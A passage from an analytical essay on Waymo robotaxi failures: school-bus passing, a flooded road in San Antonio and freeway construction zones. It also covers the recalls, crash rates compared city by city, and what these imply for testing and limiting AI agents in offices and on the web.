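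The reported events clustered in Austin. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, cites a letter from the city's school district that listed 19 incidents. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) places the violations behind the recall in Texas and Georgia. Austin and Atlanta are newer markets and account for only about 11% of Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026, so the new cities might appear to be the cause.

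The filing points to a different cause, the August software release. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with that release, which went to the whole driverless fleet. The incidents may also cluster in Austin because people were looking for them there. At least some Austin buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the district was collecting incidents. Encounter rates by city would show whether the cars really did worse in Austin, but nobody has published them.

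The fault was in competence, because the car gave one rule priority over another that should have come first. The description of the target was not obviously at fault, since Waymo had designed the car to deal with school buses. There was probably a gap in coverage too, as the tests before release either omitted this kind of encounter or failed to catch the mistake. Good behaviour around buses under the previous software was poor evidence about the new version. Waymo's reviewers use data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant", but as this case shows, it can be hard to tell which data those are.

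### Whether the fix held

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought the update was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The car was right to ask for help, but the person it asked made a mistake that changing the car's priorities could not have prevented.

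In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

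Neither statement shows how well the repair worked. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 60 in the next 27 weeks of school, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved. The total is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo's reply is about citations, which are fewer than incidents, and covers a period that includes the summer holidays. The evidence shows that violations continued after the repair, but not how much of the original defect remains.

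### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, about two months after Waymo launched in the city.

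The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo describes the defect in general terms in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026): on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The car detected the possible flooding, so the immediate fault was its response to uncertainty. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but doesn't help much in deep water. If stopping causes 1 unit of harm through delay and danger to traffic, and entering impassable water causes 1,000, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds one in 1,000.

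The weakness became apparent in San Antonio but probably existed earlier, since the recall covers systems going back to March 2022, long before Waymo served the city. About 59% of Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 were in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which CultureMap San Antonio describes as less flood-prone. Many of those miles would not have tested how the cars handle deep water. This was also a gap in coverage, and it was likely to show up in a new city with different weather.

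On the day of the flood, Waymo first narrowed the cars' approved operating conditions to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. This took only hours and didn't require the cars to get better at judging water. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

A narrower domain protects the car only if someone can predict where the water will be. In May, another Waymo car got stuck in Atlanta after a heavy downpour, although it may have been on a slower street, which the recall didn't cover. By September, Waymo had updated the software to detect floodwater better and change route. In San Antonio, the cars drove without customers for a few weeks before Waymo let them ride again.

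### Failures in the oldest cities

Driverless taxis also meet this kind of surprise in familiar cities, which suggests that new cities are not the main problem. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo reported these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles. It attributed them to software that missed the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

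Waymo had driven in these cities for years, but freeway closures were a different environment from the surface streets where it started. Whether it has driven in a city before is therefore too coarse a test of readiness.

The seven Bay Area cars also shared the same software, so their mistakes were closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

Waymo updated the cars in June and began returning them to freeways. In November it recalled 4,488 cars after they had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). With no final remedy ready, the company again narrowed the cars' operating domain by keeping them off freeways.

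### Crash rates from city to city

Waymo's crash record is much more encouraging. Waymo's own published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The human figures come from police records in the same areas. Waymo adjusts them for where in each city its cars drive, and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. The last column comes from an independent IIHS comparison of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving.

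| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Difference in all police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not included |

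The last two columns differ partly because they cover different years and kinds of crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction across its four cities, very close to Waymo's overall 82%. IIHS warns that its Austin sample was small.

Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly stable across cities. In Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles together, it is about 0.68 per million miles. As a forecast, that figure would have been about 31% too high for Austin and 16% too low for Atlanta. This is good evidence that ordinary driving carries over from one city to another. But the cars entered with maps, in conditions Waymo chose and at a pace it controlled, so this isn't evidence about what would happen without that preparation.

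The percentage reductions depend on the local drivers as well as the car. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Phoenix, yet the reduction was 87% in Atlanta and 71% in Phoenix. Measured against Phoenix's human benchmark, the Atlanta rate would be a reduction of only 58%.

The figures for newer cities are also less certain. Atlanta's rate corresponds to about seven injury crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, still far below the human rate. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries there, because it had none. But at the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta would produce about 1.9 such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of none. San Antonio isn't in the comparison because Waymo shows only cities with enough miles.

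Crash rates also leave out most of the problems that led to the recalls. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count, nor does an empty car in a flood. The human benchmark also excludes freeways. Waymo uses its approval process to judge whether a release is safe enough, and says the comparison is not meant for that purpose.

### Agents without maps, mileage or a human benchmark

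Waymo could restrict its whole fleet on the day of the flood because it owned every car, knew which roads were fast and could follow the weather. A company could get similar control over its office assistant by listing the branch's systems, suppliers and permissions, with a switch to turn off each one. There is no such list for the open web, so the operators of an agent that works there can't block off the dangerous sites and have to limit what it may do on any site.

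Few agents have as much operating experience as Waymo's cars either. A defect that affects one office task in 50,000 would appear about once a year in an office with 200 tasks a day. A supplier with 500 such offices would see it about twice a day if the offices all ran the same version, shared their records and noticed the errors. The supplier would also have to keep separate figures for different kinds of office, or the easy ones would dominate the total as Phoenix and Los Angeles dominate Waymo's miles.

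A human benchmark is easier to get. Auditors could check 1,000 of the branch's past orders and find, for example, that clerks sent two wrong ones. Compared with that rate, a limit of one serious error in 4,000 tasks would seem demanding. But beating the clerks' average wouldn't be enough, because the assistant may make mistakes they never make.

In an office, the assistant can usually stop without danger, so it can ask for help much more often than a taxi can. An order that waits until morning is unlikely to hurt anyone, while a car that stops in a fast lane might. The company should still test the people who answer by planting questions with known answers, because the car in Austin sent the right question and got the wrong reply.
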